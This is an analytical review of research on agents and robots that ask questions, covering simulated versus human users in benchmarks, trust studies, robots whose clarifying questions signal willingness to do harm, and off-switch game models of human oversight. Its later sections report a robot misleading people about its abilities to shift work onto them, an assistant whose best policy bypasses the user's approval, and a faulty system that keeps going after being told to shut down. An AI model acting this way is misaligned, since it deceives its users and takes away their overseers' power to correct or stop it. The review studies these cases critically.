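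Researchers could separate the two effects by having the oracle give the same kind of advice at fixed intervals, without any questions. Any further gain from letting the agent choose what and when to ask would measure the value of its questions. They could also have the agent ask at random, as Gao and colleagues did with DialFRED. Lin and colleagues report neither comparison, nor how many questions the agents asked. The 42.2% figure also comes from a version of the agent they prompted to reason step by step, and it is unclear whether the version with the oracle had the same prompt. The increase of 24.8 points is best read as the effect of having a knowledgeable adviser.

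### Simulated users that refuse vague questions

An overly generous answerer causes more trouble in training, because an agent can learn to exploit it. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small language model to ask questions on behalf of customer-service software. They rewarded each question according to how much the answer helped the model predict the user's true goal:

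reward = average log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − average log P(goal | conversation)

P is the probability the model assigns to each successive token in a written statement of the goal, and the average is over those tokens. The reward is log 2, or about 0.69, if an answer doubles the probability of every token, and zero if the agent asks nothing.

If the simulated user answers "Can you tell me more?" by stating the entire goal, that question earns a high reward in every conversation, and the model can succeed without learning to work out what information is missing. Deng and colleagues therefore trained the model with a strict simulated user, which reveals task details only when a question is specific and relevant. The simulated person in Trinh and colleagues' *HIL-BENCH* follows a similar rule.

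On two sets of customer-service tasks, the trained model averaged 17.8% success and asked 1.3 questions per task. Before training, it averaged 14.9% and asked 4.2 questions per task. Average success without any questions was 15.4%, so the trained model's gain over asking nothing is three or four of the 165 tasks. This comparison tests the reward rather than the strict rule.

A disadvantage of strictness is that people answer differently. A person may volunteer something useful when asked "Is there anything else I should know?" and may answer a precise question vaguely. An agent trained only with the strict user could learn to ask three narrow questions where one open question would do.

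Designers can also control the simulated user's character. *HODAgent* (2026) tests a humanoid robot system with a simulated user that has a fixed persona and a set of permitted interactions. In some tests, the user interrupts the robot while it is working. A test counts as a success only if a rule-based program confirms that the robot completed the task and a separate judge approves of how it dealt with the user. Simulating the user this way makes tests with difficult users repeatable, but they cover only the difficulties the designers thought of.

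### Live users in the SimBot Challenge

In Amazon's SimBot Challenge, embodied agents interacted with a large group of unscripted users. Shi, Ball and colleagues (2023) report in *Alexa, play with robot* that ten university teams built agents that controlled a robot in a simulated office and laboratory. From December 2022, people in the United States could play with the robots by speaking to an Alexa device with a screen. The user saw a description of the mission and its steps, but the robot had to learn about the mission from what the user said. It could ask questions, highlight objects and give feedback.

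Users often said things that were incomplete, ambiguous or unrelated to the game. Some gave one step at a time ("pick up the mug"), and others stated only the goal ("repair the broken bowl"). The robots also had to handle speech-recognition errors, which do not occur with a typed oracle. One team trained a component to detect when an instruction matched several visible objects.

Users rated their experience from 1 to 5 at the end. The five finalists' average rating rose from 3.0 to 3.9 over 22 weeks. Their mission success rate, which Amazon began measuring later, rose from 49% to 52% over eight weeks. Across the ten teams in the semifinals, people gave higher ratings to the robots that completed more missions, with a correlation of 0.92.

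It is unclear from these results whether the questions helped, because Shi and colleagues did not score questions separately or compare the robots with versions that could not ask. The teams were also improving their robots' vision, planning and suggestions during the competition. On five missions new to the robots, the finalists succeeded 55% of the time, the same rate as the basic system Amazon gave every team as a starting point. The robots could complete about half of their missions with ordinary users, but the challenge does not show how they would have scored with simulated ones.

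### The same tasks with people and with simulated users

Comparisons of that kind exist for customer-service software. Most use *τ-bench*, a benchmark in which an agent helps a customer change an order or a flight and a program checks the resulting database. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, then ran the same agent on the same tasks with 31 language models as customers. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

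The simulated customers made the agent's work easier. They tended to supply names, order numbers and dates at once, while people often began with something like "I need help with a return." This gives an agent little practice in asking for missing details. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Simulated customers were also less likely to complain when something went wrong.

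Describing people to simulated users does not always make them more lifelike. When Zhou and colleagues gave one model instructions based on their findings, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Agents were also less successful with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the role-playing instructions rather than to greater realism.

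The choice of simulated user can also change the result, by enough that readers could easily mistake the difference for an improvement in the agent. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent fixed and found that it succeeded in 67.0% of retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

Seshadri and colleagues also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks, chosen to cover six levels of difficulty. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated customer, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. They conclude that simulated users make hard tasks look harder and moderate ones look easier.

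Part of this pattern may come from how the tasks were chosen. The study measured difficulty with five runs per task and used three tasks at each level. An agent with a true success rate of 30.8% on a task would still fail all five runs about 16% of the time (0.692⁵), so some of the "0%" tasks were probably easier than they looked. Repeating the simulated runs after choosing the tasks would have shown how much of the gap was due to chance.

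This problem does not affect the comparison between groups of people, because the groups drew from the same tasks. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated user also predicted results less well for the second group. Testing with a single simulated user can therefore hide that an agent works less well for some people.

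Even the live participants in both studies were playing a role. They were given written instructions about what to want, and they had no personal stake in the outcome. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the participants also judged whether the agent had succeeded, and they considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the scoring program had marked as failures.

### Little direct evidence from embodied tasks

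*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) notes that direct comparisons of simulated and human users in interactive settings "remain scarce", and they are particularly hard to find for embodied agents. Philipov, Dongre and colleagues (2024) come close in *Simulating User Agents for Embodied Conversational-AI*, which uses TEACh's recordings. At each step of 181 sessions, they gave a language model the conversation and actions so far and had it predict whether the Commander would speak next, and for what purpose.

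The predictions were given an F1 score, which combines precision and recall as *HIL-BENCH*'s Ask-F1 does. With a few examples, GPT-4 scored 43.4% on when to speak, compared with 37.7% for a simple rule that the Commander speaks whenever the Follower has just spoken. GPT-4 scored 78.2% immediately after the Follower spoke, but only 23.7% after the Follower had moved or handled something. It was much better at predicting when a person would reply than when they would speak unprompted, for example to correct a mistake.

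GPT-4 received no images, so it lacked most of the information that might have led a Commander to step in, and newer models that accept images may do better. Some mismatches are harmless, since two people watching the same robot would not always speak at the same moment. But if a simulated user rarely interrupts at the right time, a test that relies on it can make questions look more necessary than they are. For example, a real person might have noticed the robot heading for the wrong cupboard and said so before it asked.

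Philipov and colleagues compared the model with recordings of people, and no robot acted on the model's output. The SimBot Challenge had live users but no matching simulated ones. Neither study measured how much an embodied agent's success changes when a person replaces the simulated user. The customer-service figures are a poor substitute because someone at home with a robot can watch it work, walk over and point to the cup, or hand it the cup without answering its question.

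## What a robot's question does to the person's trust and judgement

A robot's question can change a person's opinion of the robot. On hearing "Where is the cup?", one person may decide that the robot sees badly, and another that it knows its limits. Success rates do not measure this change in opinion, but it influences whether the person checks the robot's work next time or leaves it unsupervised, even around medicine. A question can also change what the person thinks of the task, including whether anyone should do it at all.

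### Trust, liking, helping and relying

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the agent is at the task. Suppose a robot brings the right medicine 70% of the time. Someone who expects 95% trusts it too much and may not read the label, while someone who expects 30% trusts it too little and may watch every step or fetch the medicine themselves. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, link over-trust to unsafe reliance and under-trust to disengagement and redundant supervision. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) uses a related term, "justified trust", for confidence in a robot that has the abilities people expect of it and communicates enough for them to understand its behaviour.

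A person's trust in a robot has to match how reliable it is at each task. If a robot always finds the cup but drops half the cups it carries, someone who expects it to succeed 75% of the time at both jobs is right about the average, but trusts it too little to find cups and too much to carry them.

Trusting a robot is different from liking it, being willing to help it or relying on it. People can like a clumsy robot without trusting it, and they may help one they know nothing about because it is blocking the corridor. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the robot unattended or accepting its choice without checking. People sometimes rely on a machine they distrust because they have no alternative.

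A questionnaire can show how much people trust a robot, but it can't show by itself whether that trust is calibrated, because the same average trust score, such as 70 out of 100, can be too high for one robot and too low for another. To measure calibration, researchers would have to ask people how likely the robot is to succeed at each of several tasks and compare their answers with how often it succeeds. None of the four main trust experiments below made that comparison. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) describes research on trust in robots as fragmented, which makes trust hard to model or measure.

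### What a question reveals about the robot

Two common expectations are that a robot's question lowers trust by exposing incompetence, and that it makes trust more accurate by showing people where the robot's abilities end. Both can be true if people expect too much of the robot, because lowering their trust then makes it more accurate. If they already expect too little, a question that lowers their trust makes it less accurate.

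The effect on trust should also depend on why the robot has to ask. A clarifying question such as "Which of these two mugs is yours?" gives people no reason to trust the robot less, because even a perfect robot would have to ask it. A help request reveals something the robot cannot do, and an information question may show that it has trouble seeing or searching. Most of the relevant experiments use help requests or information questions, so their results may not apply to clarifying questions.

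### Asking for help or giving up

*VADER* (Ahn, Gonzalez Arenas et al., 2024) tested whether people think less of a robot that asks for help. Its system uses a language model to plan the robot's actions and a vision model to check whether each one worked, and the robot can ask another robot or a nearby person for help. For the user study, the researchers told a robot in an office kitchen to clear a table and blocked its route with two chairs. One version of the robot asked the participant for help, while the other gave up without asking. Nineteen volunteers met both versions, and 18 completed all the questionnaires.

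Participants rated eight statements on a seven-point scale. Two were about trust, one in the robot's ability to do this task and one in its ability to do similar tasks. Neither rating differed significantly between the two versions. When the robot asked for help, people agreed more strongly that they had been able to help it (4.42, compared with 1.53). This was the only significant difference, and it shows little more than that they noticed the request. Ahn and colleagues conclude that asking for help did not make the robot seem incompetent.

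That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Because they were testing eight statements, the researchers required a p-value below 0.006 instead of the usual 0.05. With 18 people, a test that strict would reliably detect only a very large difference, roughly one standard deviation, and could easily have missed a moderate loss or gain in trust.

The robot that asked always finished the task and the other one did not, yet people's ratings of how successful the robot had been did not differ significantly either. Since the questionnaire did not detect this difference, its statements about trust may not have been sensitive enough to detect a change in trust.

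Delay may explain part of this. Attempts with the robot that asked took more than 15 minutes, against about five for the other robot, and most of the longer time was spent waiting for responses from a language model on remote computers. People may have given the robot that asked credit for finishing but marked it down for being slow. Ahn and colleagues also acknowledge that some statements implied the robot would always ask for help. Participants even rated the robot that never asked somewhat higher for asking in a timely fashion.

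In the study, the robot either asked for help and succeeded slowly or did not ask and failed quickly. A fairer test of whether asking lowers trust would compare the robot that asked with one that finds its own way around the chairs, so that both succeed and only the request differs.

### A likeable limitation

*Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (Cameron, Loh and colleagues, 2016) varied what a robot said when it asked for help. The robot, ROBO-GUIDE, leads visitors through a building but cannot press the buttons in the lift. Online, 364 people each watched one of four 90-second videos in which it asked a visitor to press them. In one video the robot also mentioned its limitations, for example by saying that it could not quite reach. In another it mentioned its intentions, such as getting to the robot labs. The third video included both kinds of remark, and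 the fourth included neither.

| Measure | Limitations stated / not stated | Intentions stated / not stated |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 3.77 / 3.24 | 3.60 / 3.40 |
| Ambiguity of the situation (lower is clearer) | 1.87 / 3.52 | no significant difference |
| Willingness to use the robot | 4.57 / 4.26 | no significant difference |
| Trust in its honesty and loyalty | no significant difference | no significant difference |
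| Trust in its competence | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Participants in this study watched someone else press the buttons rather than helping the robot themselves, although the paper's title refers to "user assistance". They then said how much fun the robot would be to use and whether they would use it in an unfamiliar building. This willingness rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation when the robot stated its limitations. Cameron and colleagues linked the increase to liking the robot rather than to greater clarity. Some of the liking may have come from the robot's friendliness, because its remarks about limitations included "good thing you're here to do that for me".

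The lack of an effect on trust is more informative here than in Ahn and colleagues' study, because with about 180 people on each side of the comparison, this study would usually have detected a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. People may also have been right not to change their trust in the robot's navigation, since its inability to press a button doesn't show how well it can find its way.

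The study shows why researchers should not treat liking as a substitute for trust. A few friendly remarks, mostly about the robot's limitations, made it considerably more likeable but did not significantly change how competent people thought it was.

### More trust, for mistaken reasons

People's trust appeared to rise in a field study of a robot that got stuck. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, put what looked like a delivery robot on a university campus for 15.5 hours and had it stop at a puddle with leaves in it. Two covers then flipped open like the lenses of binoculars. Anyone who bent down to look through them saw a picture of the puddle, an explanation that the robot was unsure about it, and a request for help. Passers-by could answer aloud. Most of those who helped told the robot it was safe to go on, and a few cleared the path or pushed the robot.

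The researchers interviewed people after 24 of these encounters. Ten said they trusted the robot more, six reported no real change, and one trusted it less. The increase in trust is surprising, since most people found the puddle easy to recognise. Some took the request as a sign of intelligence because the robot had noticed it was unsure. Five thought it was learning from the answers, and one of them expected it to solve the same problem by itself next time.

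None of this was true of the robot in front of them, which had no uncertainty of its own and learned nothing from the answers. Two researchers controlled it out of sight, a method called "Wizard of Oz", and one of them chose its replies from a set of prepared phrases. To the extent that people trusted the robot more because of these false beliefs, they over-trusted it. Those beliefs would be more accurate about a robot such as Thea, which does store users' answers, but a passer-by has no way to tell the two apart.

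When a robot stops at a puddle and asks about it, a person could reasonably conclude that it is worse at recognising puddles than they thought, so they should expect it to need help on a wet day. They could also conclude that it is better than they thought at stopping when unsure, so they can worry less that it will drive into something. A single report of "more trust" or "less trust" combines the two conclusions and cannot show whether the person learned either.

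The people who reported more trust were also unusual in stopping to help. The researchers' traffic counts imply that about 13,000 people walked past, but individuals or groups stopped to help 29 times. The study had no comparison robot, and people judged the change in their own trust just after an encounter that most had enjoyed. They had little to lose if the robot was wrong, unlike somebody waiting for a delivery.

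Yu and colleagues interviewed 21 people who noticed the robot but walked on, and their answers show that refusing to help is not a sign of distrust. Nine had not realised that the robot needed anything. Another nine had realised but did not get involved, five of them because the robot belonged to someone else. The other three were in a hurry.

*Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also found that admitting failure raised trust, in a controlled experiment where a chat assistant rather than a robot guided people as they built LEGO cars. People trusted the assistant more when it told them about its mistakes, and telling them early tended to help. Whether their trust was also more accurate depends on how good the assistant's instructions were.

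### Trust and tone

Heron and Lau's experiment suggests that a robot's manner can affect trust more than its results do. Participants worked with a small robot on a detective puzzle. They first had to identify a suspect from 24 pictures by asking the robot yes/no questions, then work out a location from computer logs, with or without its help. A neutral robot answered questions and checked in briefly when the person fell silent. A responsive one also offered guidance, encouragement and sympathy when the software judged that the person was struggling. Both robots worked without a human operator.

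| Measure | Responsive robot (14 people) | Neutral robot (10 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust during the interaction, out of 100 | 67 | 39 |
| Trust in the robot's performance, out of 100 | 77 | 59 |
| Overall accuracy on the puzzles | 66% | 60% |
| Identified the suspect | 9 people | 3 people |

Both differences in trust were statistically significant, but neither difference in accuracy was. Across all participants, trust had little relationship with how well they did on the puzzles, but it was higher when the robot expressed more empathy. Heron and Lau conclude that people judged the robot mainly by the quality of the interaction.

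People did not necessarily trust the responsive robot too much. The researchers rated 84% of its contributions as helpful guidance, compared with 68% for the neutral robot, and it did more of the reasoning. On the suspect task, which people could not solve without the robot, its partners succeeded about twice as often as the neutral robot's. With so few participants, the difference could be due to chance, but it could also be a real advantage that they noticed.

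The table leaves out the five sessions, of 29, in which speech recognition failed in more than 60% of exchanges. Including them reduced the estimated advantage in trust from 13–15 points to about seven on both scales, and the range of plausible values then included zero. A robot that misunderstands most of what people say gains little trust by being encouraging. Leaving out such sessions is reasonable for studying a working robot, but it could bias the comparison if the robot's style affected how often conversations broke down.

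The experiment also tested a whole manner of speaking rather than questions, and the neutral robot checked in more often, in 21% of exchanges compared with 13%. Still, a warmly worded question may earn a robot more trust than a blunt one that conveys the same need, even though the robot is no more reliable. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (Jelínek and Fischer, 2023) compared five strategies for calibrating trust in a study of 24 people, and found that a robot seemed more benevolent when it showed awareness of the situation. People can overestimate a robot's goodwill as easily as its competence.

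### When "which one?" sounds like "yes"

People can also infer from a robot's question what the robot is willing to do. In *Robot: Asker of Questions and Changer of Norms?*, Jackson and Williams (2018) argue that robots can convey this by accident, because dialogue software typically asks for clarification as soon as a command could refer to several objects, before assessing what the person is trying to achieve or whether the robot should help.

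When a command is harmless, it doesn't matter whether a robot asks for clarification before or after it checks if the command is ethical. Someone who asks "Do you mean the red ball or the blue ball?" implies that they will fetch one of the balls once they know which. But if a person tells a robot to run over Sean, and the robot asks whether they mean Sean McColl or Sean Bailey, it seems willing to run over one of them. The robot may have an ethics program that would have stopped it, but it asks the question before running that program.

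Jackson and Williams expect two kinds of harm. People will misjudge what the robot would do, which is a failure of calibration. They may also come to see the action it asks about as more acceptable. People partly learn what is acceptable from how others react, and earlier research suggests that they treat robots that talk as moral agents and can be persuaded by them. On this view, a robot that responds to a terrible order with a practical question makes the order seem more acceptable, much as a colleague asking the same question would.

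### The left computer or the right one

To test this, Jackson and Williams had 60 people in the United States read about a robot with some "rudimentary ethical training" and two computers that were important laboratory equipment. The participants rated, from 1 to 7, how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one of the computers, and how permissible the robot would think it was. Then 31 of them imagined telling the robot, "Destroy the computer", and hearing it ask whether to destroy the left one or the right one. The other 29 read the same exchange with "inspect" in place of "destroy". Everyone then gave both ratings again.

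Ratings rose more in the group that read about destroying a computer. The Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if there is a difference than if there is none, was about 9,400 for what people thought the robot believed and about 107 for their own judgement. A second analysis, which adjusted for each person's first answers, gave about 1,570 and 31. These figures don't measure how far people's opinions moved.

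The comparison group improved on an earlier study by the same researchers, in which everyone read the troubling exchange. It rules out the possibility that any clarifying question, or simply answering twice, makes people more permissive. But the two groups read different commands as well as different questions. People who imagined themselves ordering the destruction of a computer may have assumed they had a good reason, whatever the robot replied. Isolating the effect of the question would have required a group in which the person gave the same order and the robot refused or said nothing.

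The study also leaves unclear what the participants concluded. Jackson and Williams point out that people may have decided that destroying important equipment was acceptable, that the computers were not important after all, or that the robot's maker had a reason for letting it destroy computers. Only the first would mean that a moral norm had weakened, since in the other two cases people would have kept the norm and changed their minds about the facts, perhaps wrongly. The study used written descriptions and measured opinions within minutes, so it does not show that people would behave differently with a real robot, or that any change would last.

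### Checking before asking

Jackson and Williams left open how a robot should respond to an order that is both ambiguous and wrong. They suggested testing refusals, rebukes and questions such as "Do you really want me to destroy a computer?" In a later paper with two other researchers, they recommended clear refusals. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) sets out five conditions for accepting a command: the robot must know how to do the task, be physically able to do it, be free to do it now, have a role that obliges it to obey this person, and be able to obey without breaking a norm.

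The simplest remedy for the problem with "which one?" is to check the last condition before the robot asks anything:

1. List the possible meanings of the command.
2. Remove those that the robot should not carry out.
3. If none remain, refuse and explain why.
4. If one remains, act on it, provided that the person could plausibly have meant it.
5. If several remain, ask the person to choose among them.

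In an example from Briggs and colleagues, a contractor asks for another floor plank, and the robot tears a board off the neighbour's fence. The request is reasonable, but taking the neighbour's board is theft. If the robot asked, "From the pile or from the fence?", it would be offering to steal, so it has to check whether each meaning of a command is acceptable rather than checking only the command as a whole.

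KnowNo, the method that Ren and colleagues developed for deciding when to ask, removes options to which the language model assigns a low probability, but it does not check whether the remaining options are dangerous or forbidden. In the example of a plastic bowl, a metal bowl and a microwave, a robot that asked which bowl to heat would imply that either was safe, and someone who knew nothing about microwaves might believe it.

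Checking first whether an action is acceptable can be difficult, because the answer can depend on facts that only the user knows. The computer may be scrap, and destroying it may be the user's job. In that case the robot should ask about the computer's status or the user's authority before it asks which computer the user means. A robot that refuses whenever it is unsure will insult people who have done nothing wrong.

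Briggs and colleagues describe an experiment on how much the wording of such replies matters. Fifty-eight people watched videos in which a player, while an opponent was out of the room, asked a robot either for a hint on winning a board game or to check the opponent's wallet for money. The robot replied with either a disapproving question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke. People found the rebuke too harsh for the hint request and liked the robot less for it. There was weaker evidence that they found the question too mild for the wallet request, but they did not like the robot significantly less for asking it.

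The robot's reply did not affect how permissible people considered the request. Briggs and colleagues suspect that this is because neither reply implied that the robot would comply. Their explanation fits the original argument, but the study does not replicate the earlier experiment. No robot in the videos asked a practical question such as "Which pocket?", so the study could not show whether such a question would have made people more permissive in this setting. Briggs and colleagues also cite work by Jackson and Williams which suggests that clarifying questions about inappropriate actions can influence bystanders as well as the person who gave the order. They call this evidence preliminary, and it comes from the same small group of researchers. An independent study that varied only the robot's reply would be more useful than another with the original design.

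There is better evidence that people respond to a robot's objections. In experiments by two of the paper's researchers, people told a robot to knock down towers of drink cans, one of which it had just built. Nearly everyone who chose that tower while others were still standing sent the robot to another one when it protested. Many later returned to the tower, but between a third and a half of participants ended the task before the robot ran out of refusals. A hidden operator controlled the robot, which had no moral reasoning of its own. Objections can evidently sway people whether or not the robot has good judgement, so a mistaken objection could too. If the robot asks "which one?" instead of objecting, the person who answers helps choose what it damages, which may affect who is blamed.

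### Getting people to do more of the work

A robot can also influence people because they assume its behaviour shows its abilities or goals. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) describe a robot that can carry two plates but brings only one. The person concludes that carrying plates is hard for the robot and fetches the rest.

Losey and Sadigh worked out when this would benefit the robot. In their model, the robot and the person have two rounds in which to bring plates, up to two each per round, but they cannot carry at the same time. Both gain a point for every plate on the table at the end, and both lose points for their own effort:

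robot's score = plates − 0.2 × (sum of the squares of the plates it carries each round)

person's score = plates − 0.25 × (sum of the squares of the plates they carry each round)

If the robot brings two plates in each round, there are four on the table. The robot scores 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4, and the person, who does nothing, scores 4. Suppose instead that the person does not know how few points the robot loses for effort and treats its behaviour as an accurate sign of that loss. The robot brings one plate and stops. The person overestimates the loss and brings two plates in the second round. Only three plates reach the table, but the robot scores 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, while the person scores 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2. The robot scores 0.4 points more by misleading the person, who scores 2 points less.

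The outcome depends partly on what the person already knows. In the model, someone who considered that the robot might be misleading them and had good reason to think carrying was easy for it was not fooled, and the robot brought all four plates. Someone equally suspicious who had little idea how hard carrying was for the robot still ended up carrying two. Calibrated trust in this case requires knowing what the robot can do as well as being willing to doubt it.

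Losey and Sadigh then tested a similar tactic on ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to help a simulated robot balance a pendulum on a moving cart. In half of the trials, the robot always pushed in the direction that kept the pendulum upright. In the others, it began by pushing the wrong way. When it did, people did more of the work and the pendulum spent less time upright. Their agreement that the robot wanted to keep the pendulum upright was also lower, at 3.45 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.60. The robot had that goal in both cases, along with a second goal of getting the person more involved.

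When the robot misled the volunteers, they were not significantly less confident that they understood it, so they could not have relied on that feeling to detect this. But the experiment was small, and the researchers, not the robot, devised the tactic. They wrote a simple rule, based on their model, that made the robot push the wrong way at the start.

The robot in this study misled people through its actions and never asked them anything. A request for help could also mislead people, because someone who hears "I can't reach that, could you get it?" usually has to rely on the robot's claim, and models that control robots sometimes give false reports. An agent trained on a reward like DialFRED's, which can penalize a question less than a search, could learn to ask for things it could find by itself, even without aiming to deceive anyone. Its user would then come to think it less capable than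 it is.

Extra work does not always harm the person. Losey and Sadigh suggest that their approach could be useful in rehabilitation, where patients can come to depend on a robot that assists them too much. In their simulation of a person and a robot pushing a table together, misleading behaviour even improved the outcome for both. A patient can agree beforehand to a robot that makes them work harder, but someone who asks a robot to set the table has not agreed to this, and would need to know that the robot could have done more of the work itself.

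## Whether asking keeps a person in control

In Losey and Sadigh's plate-carrying model, the person freely decides how much to carry, but the robot steers that decision by controlling what the person sees of its abilities. A robot that asks questions has a similar power because it chooses when its user gets to decide.

Oversight is a person's ability to know what an agent is doing and to correct or stop it. Being consulted is neither necessary nor sufficient for oversight. Someone who watches a robot with a thumb on its stop button has oversight even if the robot never asks a question. Someone else might spend an afternoon answering a robot's questions about which shelf each glass belongs on, yet have no control over the unopened letters it throws out without asking.

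An agent that chooses when to ask also chooses what the person gets to decide. Thea's model, for example, decides when to ask and writes the question. "Should these papers go in the recycling or in the drawer?" leaves out the option of not touching them. KnowNo's statistical guarantee limits how often a list of options omits the right action in situations like those used to calibrate it, but it doesn't make the person better at choosing from the list.

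Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, describes a broadly safe model as one "not undermining appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI". This is a duty not to interfere with people's means of control. A robot could ask about everything and still violate it, for instance by carrying on after somebody told it to stop.

### The off-switch game

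*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues formally that certain kinds of agent would have reason to leave decisions to a person. The paper responds to a worry about machines that pursue goals. A robot told to fetch coffee cannot fetch it if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to disable the switch even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival.

In their game, a robot considering an action has three choices. It can act at once, without consulting the person. It can announce the action and wait, which amounts to asking permission, and the person then either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure how much the action is worth to them. The person knows this value but cannot simply write it down for the robot. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis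 of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) points out that the game fits any case in which an agent can leave a decision to somebody else.

Suppose a robot clearing out a spare room is about to take a box of papers to the tip. There is a 70% chance that the papers are rubbish, in which case removing them is worth 10 to the user, and a 30% chance that the user wants them, in which case removing them is worth −20.

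| What the robot does | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Acts without asking | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 | 1 |
| Asks someone who judges correctly | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 | 7 |
| Asks someone who errs a tenth of the time | 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 20 | 5.7 |
| Asks someone who approves everything | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 | 1 |

The last three figures do not include the penalty for asking. If the person judges correctly, asking is worth 6 more than acting alone, because the person's "no" removes the 30% chance of losing 20 without reducing the gains.

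Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the person always chooses correctly, they will allow the action exactly when it is worth taking. Waiting is therefore never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. Even a fairly confident robot has no reason to disable the switch.

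Waiting for the person's answer helps the robot only if that answer depends on what the action is worth. If the person said "no" at random, waiting could not beat the better of acting and switching off. A user who approves everything also gives the robot no information, so it gets the same value of 1 it would have got on its own, less whatever is lost by asking.

### How good the person's judgement has to be

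If the person answers wrongly with probability e, whatever the correct answer is, then asking about the box is worth 7 − 13e on average. This is better than acting alone when e is below about 46%, so a robot that is 70% confident should ask almost anyone who is right more often than a coin toss.

The more confident the robot is, the more reliable the person must be for asking to be worthwhile. Suppose the robot is 98% sure that the papers are rubbish. Acting alone is now worth 9.4, and asking the person who errs a tenth of the time is worth 8.8, because most of that person's mistakes will be keeping rubbish. With these stakes, the robot does better not to ask once it is more than about 95% sure. In a more extreme example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not show the toddler a big red off switch.

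Real people probably don't err at a constant rate, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which mistakes become rarer as more depends on the decision:

probability of approval = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

Here U is the value of the action, e is the mathematical constant and β measures how erratic the person is. If β is 5, the person would wrongly stop the useful trip to the tip 12% of the time but approve the harmful one only 2% of the time, and asking would be worth about 6.1. This assumption is optimistic because it requires the person to recognise when a decision matters and pay more attention to it.

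*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which the person signals a preference and the robot has to interpret it. The robot never disables its off switch if the person is fully rational. Otherwise, it might leave the switch working only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from, because it can't tell which one to propose.

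Wängberg and colleagues point out that a robot designed solely to benefit its user still has no incentive to let the user decide if it rates that user's judgement as poor. On this argument, the user keeps control only while the robot rates their judgement highly, which is weaker than having a right to decide. With such a right, a user could keep a box of worthless papers without having a reason that the robot would accept.

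### Objections to the game

The proofs also assume that the robot loses nothing by asking. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) credit earlier work by Freedman and Gleave with showing that the main results depend on this assumption. In the example, the robot would stop asking a perfect judge only if the loss from asking exceeded 6, but if it were 99% sure about the papers, any loss above 0.2 would be enough.

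Garber and colleagues object that the person may not know what the robot knows. In one example, an AI assistant has obtained code to delete a user's files. The user knows whether their computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two the code is for. Each possibility is equally likely. Running code that fits is worth 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Running new code on the old system crashes it, which is worth −5, and running old code on the new system fails harmlessly, which is worth −1.

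If the assistant always waits for approval without saying which code it has, the user's best policy is to refuse on the old system and approve on the new one, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code straight away and waits only when it has new code. It is therefore best for the assistant to bypass the user half the time, even though the user is perfectly rational and wants the same thing as the assistant.

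But according to the same paper, always deferring is among the best policies if the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed. In this example, it would only have to say which system the code is for. The user could then approve exactly the two cases in which the code fits, and the average would rise to 2. So it matters a good deal whether a robot only asks "May I go ahead?" or first says what it has found.

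More communication does not reliably solve this problem, however. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the assistant goes from always waiting to almost never waiting when it is allowed one more message. In another, the assistant waits less often when the user knows more about their own computer. Household robots are usually a difficult middle case, because the robot can see the room and the user cannot, but the user knows things about its contents that no camera would show.

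Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the argument fails when the robot's designers have made a mistake, which is when people most need an off switch. In Carey's example, an AI system has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes it count a serious loss as a gain. When the person tells the faulty system to shut down, it carries on because it calculates that nothing could be better for the person. No instruction can correct it, because it is certain about the thing it has got wrong. The damage is 50 and happens 5% of the time, so the average loss is 2.5, while the most anybody could gain from the system is 2.

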